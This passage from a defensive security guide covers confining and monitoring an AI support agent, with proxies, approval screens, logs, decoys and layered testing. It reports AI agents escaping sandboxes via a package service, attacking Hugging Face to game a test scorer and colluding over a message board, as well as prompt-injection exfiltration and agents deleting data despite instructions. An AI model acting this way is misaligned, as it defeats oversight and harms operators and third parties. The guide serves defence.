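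A domain name identifies the company that runs a server, but not the customer whose account receives the data. Mandiant's consultants exploited the same gap when they had an assistant copy code to their own GitHub account. Anthropic concluded that an entry on the list of allowed domains is better understood as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function available at that address. If the model supplier's address offers file storage as well as the model, a rule that names only the domain permits both.

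The shop can route the harness's traffic through a proxy that checks more than the destination:

| What the proxy checks | Upload to the attacker's account | Upload to the shop's account | Ordinary use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Domain and account | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Domain, account and requested function | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

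Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks which account a request uses. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the token issued to that session, so it rejects a key supplied by an attacker. It also blocks some requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic could not make the same account check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

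Checking the function as well would protect the shop if the attacker had a copy of its key and could later download files from its account. But somebody has to update the rule whenever the supplier changes how its service works, and a mistake would stop the agent.

The proxy is also another component that can fail. It has to decrypt the traffic to see the account and the function, so whoever controls it can read everything the harness sends. Anthropic found that well-established isolation software held up, but the filter it had written itself failed. Commercial filters have flaws too. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes one in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let an agent send data outside the approved network. AIR, a security startup, found and demonstrated the flaw.

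### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident that prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, OpenAI's agents got around much more elaborate controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 machines, gained full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

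METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Any route that one agent found became available to the others on the board.

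The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They did not examine the company's infrastructure, so the following account of which controls fell short comes from OpenAI.

| Control | Why it was insufficient |
|---|---|
| No direct internet access | Agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet |
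| A separate sandbox for each agent | Many agents used the same package service and could communicate through it |
| Isolation from the host | Agents gained full control of machines underlying their sandboxes |
| Testing of the sandbox | OpenAI had tested it, but the package service had flaws that nobody knew about |
| Repairs after an earlier break-in | OpenAI closed the known route and resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another |

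OpenAI has since required virtual machines for high-risk code and added separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach, and using its own models to test the boundaries regularly.

The package service was legitimately on the list of permitted destinations. An agent with restricted network access can still get around the restriction if it finds an unintended path through an approved service (InfoQ, 2026). The shop should therefore check what each service on its own list can connect to. The order database needs no outgoing connections, and the refund service needs to connect only to the payment company. The mail server has to send mail to anyone, so it should get security updates first.

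### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Nobody outside OpenAI had hijacked these agents, and OpenAI says no human directed their actions. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Some joined in because of messages from other agents.

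Instructions from a trusted person can also be harmful. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says only restrictions on the agent's environment could reliably have prevented this, because the instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

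A rule that blocks unlisted addresses works the same way whether the connection attempt results from a hostile email, a deceived employee, a malicious package or a model taking a shortcut. Confinement is therefore useful against causes the organization has not anticipated.

An ordinary support agent is less dangerous than OpenAI's incident suggests. The main model in the incident was an unreleased research prototype, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its products use. In later experiments with the same kind of test, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. The shop's agent also has easier tasks. But its model may change with every update, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable hacking abilities soon.

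### When the sandbox is misconfigured

A sandbox is part of the platform, so relying on one may mean trusting the platform again. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that configuration errors had left routes to the internet open in Anthropic's evaluations. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* states that if the sandbox software is missing or cannot create the sandbox, the agent's job runs without it by default. The job's log shows a warning, but nobody has a reason to check it if the job otherwise finishes normally.

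Independent layers make a single mistake less serious. Suppose the sandbox's network rules and a separate firewall are each misconfigured 5% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong at once 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If one engineer copies the same list into both, the mistakes are related, and the firewall might be wrong in a fifth of the cases where the sandbox is wrong. Both would then be wrong 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the time, four times as often. The shop should have different people maintain the two lists if it can, and neither the agent nor the harness should be able to change them. Two layers that use the same kernel also share its flaws, as Red Hat's test showed.

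Refusing by default makes forgotten updates easier to notice. If the shop moves its order database and nobody updates the list of allowed addresses, the agent stops answering questions about orders and staff find out within the hour. With a list of forbidden addresses, a forgotten entry would leave a route open without anyone noticing. Similarly, a job should fail if its sandbox cannot start, and GitLab added a setting for this in version 19.6. GitLab warns that the setting cannot guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own version of the sandbox software.

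The shop can test its rules from inside a copy of the agent's environment, as it did with the outside web page. It should also:

- look up an internet name that is not on the list;
- try to change the sandbox's own settings file;
- send the model supplier a harmless request with a key from a second account;
- disable the sandbox and confirm that the agent refuses to start.

These measures mostly address foreseeable mistakes. They would not have revealed the flaws in OpenAI's package service, and they do not stop wrongful refunds, which use only permitted connections. To limit the harm from an unknown flaw in the sandbox, the shop can run the code tool on a separate machine from the harness and create a new virtual machine for each email. Code that escaped would find no keys there, but it could read other customers' attachments until the shop rebuilt the machine.

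## Requiring approval, keeping records and stopping a compromised agent

Confinement does not stop wrongful refunds, so the shop can also have a person check the riskiest refunds before the money is sent. It can watch for signs that an attacker has taken over the agent and prepare to stop the agent quickly.

### Which actions should wait for a person

An agent should wait for approval before taking an action that is costly, irreversible or unusual for that agent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirming high-stakes or irreversible actions so that a person can catch errors before they spread, whether they come from an attack or a misunderstanding.

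Refunds are hard to undo, but most of the shop's 20 a day are small and routine. The policy check could hold a refund for approval if it:

- exceeds $75;
- would be the customer's third in 90 days;
- concerns an order more than 60 days old.

These rules might hold two refunds a day for approval. Ordinary code has to apply the rules, since a hijacked model could describe its own refund as routine. Refunds held overnight will annoy a few honest customers, who have to wait until morning. Refunds above $100 don't need an approval screen, because the policy blocks them and staff handle those emails themselves.

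### A poor approval screen and a good one

Many approval prompts show little more than this:

```
The agent wants to use the refund tool.

[Approve]   [Refuse]
```

The approver can't see the amount, the recipient or the reason, so she has nothing to check. A better screen for one of the held refunds might look like this:

```
REFUND WAITING FOR APPROVAL

Shop's rule      Refund damaged goods, up to the price paid.
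                 Above $75, the customer must send a photograph.
Exact action     Refund $92.00 for order 5120, a stand mixer
Money goes to    The card used for the purchase, ending 2291
Requested by     An email from the customer's address at 02:14   [open]
Evidence         The email says the bowl is cracked.             [open]
Missing          There is no photograph.
Consequence      The shop pays $92.00 and may not get it back.
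                 This is the customer's third refund in 90 days. [open]

[Approve this refund]   [Refuse]   [Refuse and block this customer's refunds]
```

The harness should fill in these lines from the order database, the mail server and the shop's own rules. If the agent wrote them, an attacker could supply the recommendation through an injected email. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people and found that only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. In one scenario, a hidden note in a job application biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. The paper concludes that a useful warning interrupts the person's work and takes little effort to verify, which is why the screen links to the evidence.

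The screen follows four principles from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026): repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its consequence, and link each claim to its evidence. The paper addresses actions that look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in the request all look right.

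Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom used one screen to make 12 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
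| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less certain that reorganising the information helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The screen also depends on software to find the relevant history, and in a separate test that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

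An approval should cover only the action shown to the person approving it. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an exception once and then let the agent repeat it. If someone at the shop approves a $92 refund on order 5120, the agent should still need a new approval to refund order 5121.

### What repeated prompts do to attention

People pay less attention to approval prompts when they see many harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work.

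Anthropic tested attention to approval prompts more directly with 1,053 paid testers in a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts.

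The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused many more unsafe requests, even with the poorest screen. Each made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. Someone who approves refunds at the shop might go weeks without seeing an attack.

Users who tire of prompts often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly treat a tired user's clicks as permission.

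### Asking about everything, asking about little, or letting a model decide

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time per person |
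|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which approved some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules that the participant set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, but people approved 46% of them.

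These results don't show that advance rules are always worse. Yan recruited some participants only for the rules group, so assignment was not fully random, and the difference between that group and the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The study still suggests that the shop should give its approvers a firm test, such as requiring a photograph for any refund above $75, instead of asking them whether a refund seems reasonable.

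In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether to allow most actions, instead of a person. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower step reconsiders them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If nobody is available, the session ends.

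In Anthropic's first evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, or about 40. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond the user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not be agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

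Later results vary widely with the test. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest models even with no permission checks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reported that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

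Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A classifier like this would help the shop less than it helps a programmer. Without the customer's email, it can't tell whether the kettle was cracked, and with it, the classifier has the same weakness as a model that reads the email to set permissions. The shop could let a model hold refunds for review beyond those the fixed rules hold, but it should never let a model release one the rules have held.

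Requiring approval for only a few actions also saves staff time. At 33 seconds per review, checking all 333 replies and 20 refunds would take more than three hours a day. Checking only the refunds would take about 11 minutes, but nearly all of them would be legitimate, so the reviewer might soon start approving them out of habit. Checking only the two held refunds would take about a minute.

### What to record and where to keep it

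When a customer disputes a refund or an alarm goes off, the shop needs records that show what happened. In the kettle example, it should keep the following:

| Record | Entry for the kettle refund | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | The email, its authenticated sender, and the order fields the agent read | Where did the request come from? |
| Tool calls and results | Refund of $38 on order 4417, with the payment company's reference | What did the agent do? |
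| Policy decisions | Allowed, with the version of the policy and the rule that applied | Did the action follow the rules? |
| Credentials used | The refund token's identifier and limits, without the secret itself | Which access must the shop revoke? |
| Approvals | None required | Who accepted the risk? |

The log should also include refused calls and retries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is refused, changes the text and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an investigator can't tell that the agent first tried something forbidden. A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. For example, without the approver's name, nobody can tell whether the right person approved a $92 refund.

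An attacker who controls the agent will want to erase these records, so the agent and the harness should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs in four levels:

1. Anyone with access can change the log without detection.
2. The system accepts new entries but does not allow deletion or reordering.
3. Each entry contains a checksum of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.
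4. The system also signs entries cryptographically, so an outsider can verify them.

A chain of checksums without signatures is not enough, because someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every checksum. The shop can keep the log and its signing key on a separate machine. A compromised harness could still send false entries or none at all, so the refund service and the mail server should keep their own records. A mismatch between the records, such as 50 refunds listed by the refund service and 20 by the harness, would reveal a problem.

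Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and counted 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses rather than missing logs, and they use them only as indirect evidence that the projects could not support a reliable investigation. Members of their own group built the scanner. Their review of earlier research is more direct evidence, since only two of the approaches it covered protected records against undetected changes.

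Logging adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. In another of the group's tools, checking each call and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes at least a second to respond. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the log will contain customers' emails and addresses. The shop should restrict who can read it and delete old entries on a fixed schedule.

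### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can read these records as they arrive and raise an alarm when a run, meaning the handling of one email, looks hijacked. As with the email detector, most alarms will be false because honest emails far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose attackers hijack 10 of the month's 10,000 runs, and the monitor catches 90% of hijacked runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% are real. Staff who investigate them could become as inattentive to alarms as users are to permission prompts.

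The shop can increase the share of alarms that are real by raising them only on rare, valuable actions. The approval rules hold about 60 refunds a month. Suppose eight of the ten hijacked runs attempt such a refund, because these are worth the most to an attacker. If the monitor raises alarms only on these 60 runs, it produces 8 × 0.90 = 7.2 true alarms and 52 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5 false ones, so about 93% are real. Unusual refunds may look more suspicious even when they are honest. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones, about 58% of the alarms would still be real.

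This monitor would miss the other two hijacked runs, and an attacker who learned the rules could keep each refund at $74. The shop should therefore also count refunds. It normally pays fewer than one an hour, so a sixth within an hour should trigger an alarm, whatever the amounts.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that gives no access and raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. The shop could put a fake payment key in the old log file where the contractor found the real one. No legitimate program needs it, so a single use is strong evidence of an intruder. If in one month three of the ten hijacked runs try the key and a legitimate program tries it once, three of the four alarms are real. A decoy won't reveal an attacker who only persuades the agent to issue ordinary refunds.

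Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against AI agents in a small laboratory. An attacking agent tried to export protected records from a server that leaked its real key on a debugging page. The agent succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 after Ghifiardi closed it. Replacing the leaked key with a decoy stopped the export just as effectively. The decoy added no measurable prevention beyond fixing the leak, but it identified the attacker and revoked its access in 19 of 20 sessions.

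The decoy's position also mattered. In two earlier trials, an agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the server because it found the real key first. The shop should move its real key, then put the decoy where a thief would look for the real one.

An alarm can trigger an automatic response. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the server refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy system. But in another test, a legitimate agent found a decoy key, used it instead of its own and lost access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends a temporary response, such as the 15-minute block used in the tests. These experiments used small models and one simulated server, so the rates may not hold for a stronger attacker.

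### What late detection costs

The refund limits determine how much a delay can cost. The table gives the most an attacker could take before the shop stops the agent, assuming every fraudulent refund is for $100.

| Time until the shop stops the agent | 50 refunds in 24 hours | Also at most 5 an hour | Also at most $1,500 in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| One day | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
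| Ten days | $50,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 |

Under the original limits, detecting a compromise after an hour may save no more than detecting it after a day, because an attacker can use all 50 refunds in the first few minutes. An hourly cap makes fast detection worthwhile. The refund service should enforce the cap and pause all refunds when the agent reaches it, since nobody at the shop will read an alarm at 3 a.m.

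These figures apply only while the limits hold. They also leave out the cost of leaked addresses and of false promises in emails, which the shop cannot easily cap.

### Responding to a hijacked agent

The shop should write down the response in advance and give at least two staff the access to carry it out. The order of the steps matters because some destroy what later ones need.

1. **Stop the agent.** Staff should shut down the harness or block it from outside. Telling the model to stop is unreliable. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The refund service should also cancel any refunds still waiting.
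2. **Revoke its tokens.** As described earlier, the shop should start with the credentials that can obtain new tokens. It should also cancel the mailbox token and the database key.
3. **Preserve the records.** Staff should copy the logs, the suspicious emails, the agent's stored memory and the disks of its virtual machines before anyone repairs or restarts anything. The shop creates a new virtual machine for each email, so routine clean-up could otherwise delete the evidence.
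4. **Reverse the actions.** The records give a list of every refund, reply and database change since the first suspicious run. Staff can ask the payment company to recover refunds, restore altered orders and write to customers who received false information. Some of the money will probably be gone.
5. **Clear stored memory.** The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its original source has disappeared. The support agent's memory includes the summaries it saved in order records. The shop should delete everything the agent wrote after the hijacking began, or restore an earlier copy.
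6. **Find the entry point.** Staff should trace the first wrongful action back through the tool call and the inputs to the email, record or software package that caused it. If the records show a refund but no matching run of the model, the likely cause is a stolen key.

The shop should restart the agent only after closing that entry point. If the shop can't find the entry point, it can run the agent without the refund tool and have staff pay the 20 refunds a day by hand, which is inconvenient but manageable.

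## Testing the combined defences and deciding whether to deploy

Each of the shop's defences should limit the damage when another one fails. The shop can check this by deliberately causing failures on the same kind of test copy it used for the email filter. It should decide how large a loss it will accept before testing, because a bad result is easier to excuse after seeing it. Suppose the shop will accept losing at most $1,500 in refunds and the details of 100 customers before an alarm goes off or the agent stops.

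### Dictating the model's tool calls

To imitate an attacker who has beaten every filter, the tester replaces the model with a short program that sends the harness whatever tool call the tester types. The rest of the agent stays the same. If the agent uses a quarantined model, the tester also writes that model's answers, and if the agent has a code tool, the tester writes the programs that tool runs.

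The tester first tries calls that the rules forbid, such as a $101 refund, a refund on a stranger's order or a second reply to the same email. For most rules, one call just inside the limit and one just outside are enough, because ordinary code produces the same result every time for the same input. Rules that count refunds also need several calls sent at the same moment, in case two of them read the count before either updates it.

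The tester then tries to do as much harm as the rules allow. Suppose the refund service pauses all refunds once the agent has made five in an hour, stops them once they total $1,500 in 24 hours, and holds any refund above $75 for approval. A tester who hurries gets 5 × $75 = $375 before the pause. One who makes only four refunds an hour gets $300 an hour and reaches the $1,500 cap in the fifth hour. The slow attack costs four times as much, and a test that tried only a burst would miss it.

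The shop should use the payment company's and mail server's records to measure the loss, not the harness's own log. It should not deploy the agent if any forbidden call takes effect or if permitted calls cause a loss above the shop's limit.

These results do not depend on how the model behaves, so they remain valid when the shop changes models or if an agent acts differently during an evaluation, which *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and other security agencies, says is possible. The test also covers harm without an attacker, since an agent can do damage on its own with the same permissions an attacker would use. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

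### Switching off one control at a time

Next, an administrator turns off one platform control at a time, and the tester repeats the most damaging calls. For each control, the shop records the largest loss that becomes possible, which other control stopped the attack, and how long it took someone to notice. Deployment should wait if one missing control lets the loss exceed the limit, or if the agent keeps running and nobody learns that the control is off.

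The monitor needs this test as much as the sandbox does. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that American agencies advise operators to test their own monitors by attacking them, and to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering.

### Giving the tester a copied credential

The tester then receives a copy of each credential the harness holds and tries to use it from a computer outside the shop. This tests the defences as if the platform had leaked its credentials. The shop measures what each copy can read, change or spend, and whether its use raises an alarm. Partway through, the shop revokes the credentials without telling the tester and records how long the copies keep working. The shop should not deploy the agent if any copy can exceed the shop's limit, do anything outside the agent's job or keep working after it is revoked.

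The table gives invented results for the support agent.

| Test | What happened | Loss before an alarm or stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated calls that break the rules | The policy check refused all 40 | None | Pass |
| Dictated refunds within the rules | The daily cap stopped the tester in the fifth hour | $1,500 | Pass, at the limit |
| Policy check switched off | The refund service kept its limits, but the agent looked up strangers' orders and put 20 customers' details in each reply | 120 customers' details in six replies | Block |
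| Sandbox network rules switched off | A separate firewall stopped the code tool's upload and alerted staff | None | Pass |
| Monitor switched off | The agent kept working and nobody noticed | $1,500 | Block |
| Copied refund token | The refund service refused it without the private key | None | Pass |
| Copied database key | The tester read all 20,000 orders | 20,000 customers' details | Block |

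The policy check and database key failures have the same cause. The database lets the harness read every order, and only the policy check limits it to the current customer's orders. The shop can fix both by moving the key into a small lookup service that gets the email's sender from the mail server and returns only that person's orders. An attacker who compromised the harness could still read the orders of anyone who wrote in during the attack. To fix the monitor failure, the shop can have the monitor send the refund service a signal every minute, and have the service pause refunds when the signal stops. The shop should then repeat all the tests, because the repairs may have broken something else.

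### How the layers combine

Suppose testing suggests that 2% of hostile emails hijack the agent, the policy lets through 10% of the harmful actions a hijacked agent attempts, and the monitor misses 50% of those. If the layers fail independently, the share of hostile emails that cause harm is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the policy check and the monitor read their rules from the same settings file, and an error in that file disables both. Every hijacking then causes harm. If p is the chance that the error is present when a hostile email arrives, the share becomes

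0.02 × [(1 − p) × 0.10 × 0.50 + p].

| Chance of the shared error | Hostile emails that cause harm | Share of the harm that occurs while the error is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | None |
| 1% | 0.12% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.29% | 69% |

If the chance of the error is 10%, a monitor that missed 25% of harmful actions instead of 50% would lower the harm only from 0.29% to about 0.25%. Halving the chance of the error would lower the harm to about 0.20%, so the shop would gain more from separating the two settings files than from buying a better monitor.

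The averages also don't show when the harm happens. While the error is present, 2% of hostile emails succeed, which is 20 times the usual rate, and an attacker who notices the error can send more of them.

Layers can also fail together because the attacker chooses what to attempt. The 10% is an average over the harmful actions that testers tried. An attacker who knows the policy will request only actions it allows, so the policy will stop none of them. The share of hostile emails that cause harm then rises to 0.02 × 1 × 0.50 = 1%. Multiplying failure rates is useful for comparing two designs but predicts losses poorly. The refund caps are more dependable because they limit the loss however the layers fail.

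The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary case much like the shop's. An organisation adds an outside company's scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on saved permission decisions instead of checking each request, and nothing separates it from neighbouring agents, so the attacker also reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

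The shop can look for its own shared causes of failure by listing the machine, administrator account, settings file, supplier and data that each control depends on. Anything listed for more than one control is a possible shared cause. For example, if the agent and the monitor use the same model, one misleading email may fool both. The shop can then break the shared part on the test copy and count how many controls stop working. Engineers call this chaos testing, and the allied agencies recommend it for agents. Testing shared parts also takes less work than testing every pair of controls, which few shops will do, since eight controls form 28 pairs.

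### What a benchmark score can support

A benchmark such as AgentDojo, with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, tests an agent against fixed attacks written in advance. A high attack success rate is a good reason to reject a defence, but a low rate is weaker evidence in its favour, because adaptive attackers broke 12 published defences, most of which had scored well on fixed attacks. If 300 attack emails all fail, the true success rate for similar emails could still be 1%, since 300 failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300). That estimate also doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who will send different emails.

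Narisetty and colleagues propose a fuller test for defences that check an agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy and may reword the attack, forge where data came from, look for side channels or try to deceive the person who approves actions. The tester reports the attack success rate, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes compared with an undefended agent, how often it asks for approval, and the overhead of running the defence. They have carried out only part of this test, using a single handwritten attack on Progent.

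The other figures matter because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose one version of the support agent resists all 50 test attacks but sends 40% of honest emails to staff, while another fails once and sends 5%. The difference between no failures and one in 50 could easily be chance, but the first version would certainly give staff 3,500 more emails a month. With refunds capped, the shop could reasonably choose the second.

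Chu also found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks in which text planted in one session takes effect in a later one. Chu alone classified the 116 papers, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but researchers have demonstrated such attacks. One of them, MINJA, used only ordinary queries to put false entries in an agent's memory, and 98.2% of its attempts to do so succeeded. The shop can test for this itself by getting hostile text into an order summary on Monday and checking on Friday whether the agent acts on it.

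A test result applies only to the version tested. Help Net Security describes a malicious tool server, postmark-mcp, whose publisher released 15 clean versions before adding one line that stole data, so a test of any of those 15 would have found nothing. Frequent updates make this problem harder to manage. Of 53 agent projects tracked by OWASP, a software security foundation, seven release updates daily or faster, and one averaged a release every eight hours.

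The shop can't have a person attack every release, but it can automate the tests that use dictated calls and copied credentials, and run them after any change to a model, tool or setting. When it introduces a new model, system prompt or tool, it should also run the honest test emails again and have someone make a fresh attempt, adapting the attack as they go. When it adds a tool or widens a permission, it should also repeat the tests that switch off each control.

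### What official and industry guidance asks for

The Frontier Model Forum issued its brief in June 2026, a month after the allied agencies' document. OWASP lists ten categories of risk for agents, and Help Net Security reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of them. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that a September executive order made federal agencies use the term, and covers ten further NIST principles on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions.

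None of this guidance treats filtering as sufficient. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone, the allied agencies want several overlapping controls, and NIST's identity principles state that "guardrails alone are insufficient". To stop a confused deputy, NIST combines delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and access decisions made by fixed rules.

The October practices don't assume a correctly configured platform either. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. Before restarting an agent after an incident, operators should confirm that its monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanism all work.

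The documents divide the work as follows:

| Guidance | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anticipate likely uses; defend the model against prompt injection and corrupted memory | Isolate the agent, limit its access, validate its inputs and outputs, monitor it and keep records |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Build in human control, a separate identity for each agent and overlapping controls; test with simulated attackers | Identify likely threats, increase the agent's independence in stages, monitor it and test it regularly |
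| NIST, NSA and CISA | All ten practices, if the organisation trains or evaluates highly capable agents | The practices "may also apply" |

The allied agencies assign duties in both columns to companies that sell agents. The Forum also gives users a role, because the damage from a failure grows with the permissions they have granted. A shop that buys its agent is a deployer under all three documents, so it can't leave testing to its supplier.

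The October practices fit the shop least well. They concern agents that break their operator's rules without being instructed to, and National Law Review points out that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. If a customer's email hijacked the shop's agent and made it pay unauthorised refunds, that would not meet the definition of an incident, although it would if the agent had paid them on its own. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed, although one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties.

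The guidance offers few criteria for deciding whether an agent is safe enough to deploy. Neither the Forum nor the allied agencies give an acceptable attack success rate, a minimum number of test attempts or a maximum loss. The October practices leave senior management to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Forum says many agent security problems have no standard benchmark or adversarial testing method, and the allied agencies say gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation nearly impossible.

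Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that people who answered a US government inquiry wanted guidance on implementation. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet its identity principles. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by December 18. The draft is meant to inform later standards. Until those exist, the shop has to set its own pass marks, such as the $1,500 and 100 customers above.

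### The objection that layers do more harm than good

Every layer costs money, needs upkeep and can fail in its own way. The allied agencies acknowledge that each component of an agent system gives attackers another way in, but they also suggest adding a second agent to check the first one's tasks. Some layers have helped attackers. The attack on LiteLLM began with a security scanner. In the Cursor flaw described earlier, the list of permitted commands made the attack easier because the editor automatically approved the commands the attacker needed.

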